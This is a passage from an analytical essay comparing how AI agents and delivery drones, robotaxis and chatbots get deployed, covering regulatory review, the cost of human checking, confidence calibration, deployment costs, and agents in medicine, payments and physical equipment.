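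The US government has also begun to review models before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

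These delays last weeks, while the FAA took about ten and a half months to review six Amazon sites in Florida. The AI review also covers the whole model, so a company that passes can sell it everywhere at once, whereas a drone company needs approval for each area.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing. They argue that governments can't keep powerful AI scarce, because it has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They see voluntary evaluations as fairly mild and possibly useful, since these could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. They also point out that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a tool. So the slow adoption they expect among hospitals and law firms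 gives little protection against criminals.

The need for regulatory approval therefore generally delays AI agents much less than it delayed drones. An agent that helps write software, for example, needs no such approval. Some fields have older and stricter rules. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for uses it classifies as high-risk.

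### Supervision

One pilot can oversee many drones because the software handles normal flight and raises an alert when something goes wrong. People supervise most agents differently, by checking the finished work. Whether that saves time depends on how long the check takes. If a person needs *w* minutes to do a task, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a check takes *c* minutes, the person's average time per task with the agent is

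*c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

because the person has to redo the failures. The agent saves time whenever *c* is less than *p* × *w*. For an hour's work and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a 15-minute check brings the person's time down to 21 minutes. If the check takes 50 minutes, as it might for a legal argument with many citations, the saving is only four minutes.

This helps explain why agents spread early in programming, where automatic tests do much of the checking. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan makes a similar comparison. He finds agents that research a topic and write a report more useful than agents that shop, because a shopping agent takes costly actions in the real world. A user can ignore a bad report but may find that a bad order has already shipped.

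Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable with nobody checking its work. At 1,000 tasks a day, it would fail on 100, and no one would know which ones.

To avoid checking all of an agent's work, a company needs the agent to flag doubtful cases, as a drone's software does. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by asking each agent to rate its confidence after a task. Recent models' average confidence matches their average success rate much better than earlier models' did. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them matches perfectly, and its ratings still don't help the company find the failures. Recent models have become better at rating their failures lower than their successes on the customer-service tasks, but not on the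 research tasks, where some of the newest models are worse.

Drones can also fail without their software registering any uncertainty, as happened in the MK30s' false landings. Supervision is probably the cause of delay that most affects agents now, because most of the saving from an agent disappears if someone has to read everything it does.

### Cost and local conditions

A drone company has to pay for aircraft and sites before it can grow, but a company that wants a thousand more AI agents needs only more computing time. It therefore avoids the problem of quiet drone sites, where a few deliveries a day had to cover all the rent. This is the strongest part of the argument that agents will be deployed quickly.

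Running an agent still costs money, and the amount is hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same model used very different amounts of computing from one run of a task to the next, especially on the research tasks. Gemini and many of the Claude models also took many more actions when a task was hard.

Paying a person to check an agent's work may cost more than running the agent. Suppose a run costs $2, a 15-minute check of each run costs $12.50, and the agent retries after each failure, with a 90% chance of success each time. The average cost per finished task is then $14.50 ÷ 0.9, or about $16, of which computing accounts for about $2. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern resembles that of early drone services, which needed several people for each aircraft.

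Local conditions also matter for AI agents, although agents don't need a landing site. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an agent that works well in one company may need to learn the job again in the next. Privacy rules can stop it from carrying over what it learned. Setting up an agent for each customer is a little like preparing a drone site. In the newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised advice about pesticides.

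Patel's point about pooled learning suggests that this will get easier with each customer. Zipline saw a similar pattern around Dallas, where its newer sites became busy in days, compared with weeks for its first. The first few installations may therefore be a poor guide to how long later ones will take, if customers let the supplier reuse what it learns.

### Robotaxis and chatbots

People may cite Amazon's drones partly because they were so late, so a fairer test includes other kinds of autonomous machines and some software. The table counts a service as deployed from the date when ordinary customers could routinely use it.

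| Service | First public showing | Open to ordinary customers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's drones | December 2013 | November 2024 | 10.9 years |
| Wing's drones | August 2014 | April 2019 | 4.6 years |
| Waymo's robotaxis | October 2010 | October 2020 | 10 years |
| OpenAI's chatbot | Mid-2020 | November 2022 | About 2.5 years |

Google revealed its self-driving cars in October 2010, with a person behind the wheel. Ten years later the project, by then called Waymo, opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in Phoenix. OpenAI first showed GPT-3, the model family behind ChatGPT, in 2020, about 2.5 years before it released ChatGPT. GPT-3 was not itself a chatbot, so that gap includes some product development as well as waiting.

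Waymo grew fast once it had a working service. Launches in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026 brought it to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles in five markets within a week (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard (2026)) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. That is at least four times as many as Walmart's drone deliveries across the country in the summer. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in the state carry no passenger, much as a delivery drone flies home empty.

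Like delivery drones, robotaxis grew rapidly after a long wait, but they kept expanding city by city. Evidence of safety did not remove every obstacle. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and mentions continuing resistance to them.

Unlike delivery drones, ChatGPT did not need a regulator's approval to add users, and it reached 100 million in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the popular chart of this growth compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until your friends join. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Both objections are fair, but 200 million users within about 14 months is still very fast.

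Four services are too few to establish a rule, and the lags of the two drone companies differ by more than six years. But the service with the short lag is the chatbot, whose mistakes are mostly text that the reader can check or ignore. AI agents fall somewhere between a chatbot and a robotaxi, depending on what they have permission to do.

### The agents most like drones

An agent resembles a drone most when its mistakes are hard to reverse, a regulator or insurer has a say in its use, and a person can't easily check each action. Agents that operate physical equipment fit all three conditions. Amodei expects powerful AI to control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and the AI Futures Project concedes that companies face more barriers where they must build robots or refit factories. An agent that controls a pump or a warehouse robot also has to deal with dust, worn parts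 and people in the way, so its tests will miss some conditions, just as Amazon's did.

Medicine resembles drone delivery when an agent makes the decision itself. Doctors already use AI to transcribe notes and offer second opinions, and medical device and malpractice rules hardly slow that down. But an agent that prescribed a drug without a doctor would face much the same demand for proof as a drone flying over a suburb.

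The answer is less clear for payments. In the customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. Some payment errors can be reversed, and a bank can cap the amount an agent may send. Such a cap limits the damage from any one mistake, as a low flight limit did for early drone services.

A bank can also gather evidence in a way that drone companies could not. It can have the agent propose each payment while a clerk keeps making the real decision, and then compare the two. To show that the agent makes an error less than once in 100,000 payments, the bank would need about 300,000 payments without an error. At 10,000 payments a day, that takes a month and puts no money at risk. If the bank then changes the model, it has to start the count again, as Amazon did with each new aircraft. An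 agent that runs a pump can't be tested this way so easily, because a proposed setting doesn't show what the pump would have done.
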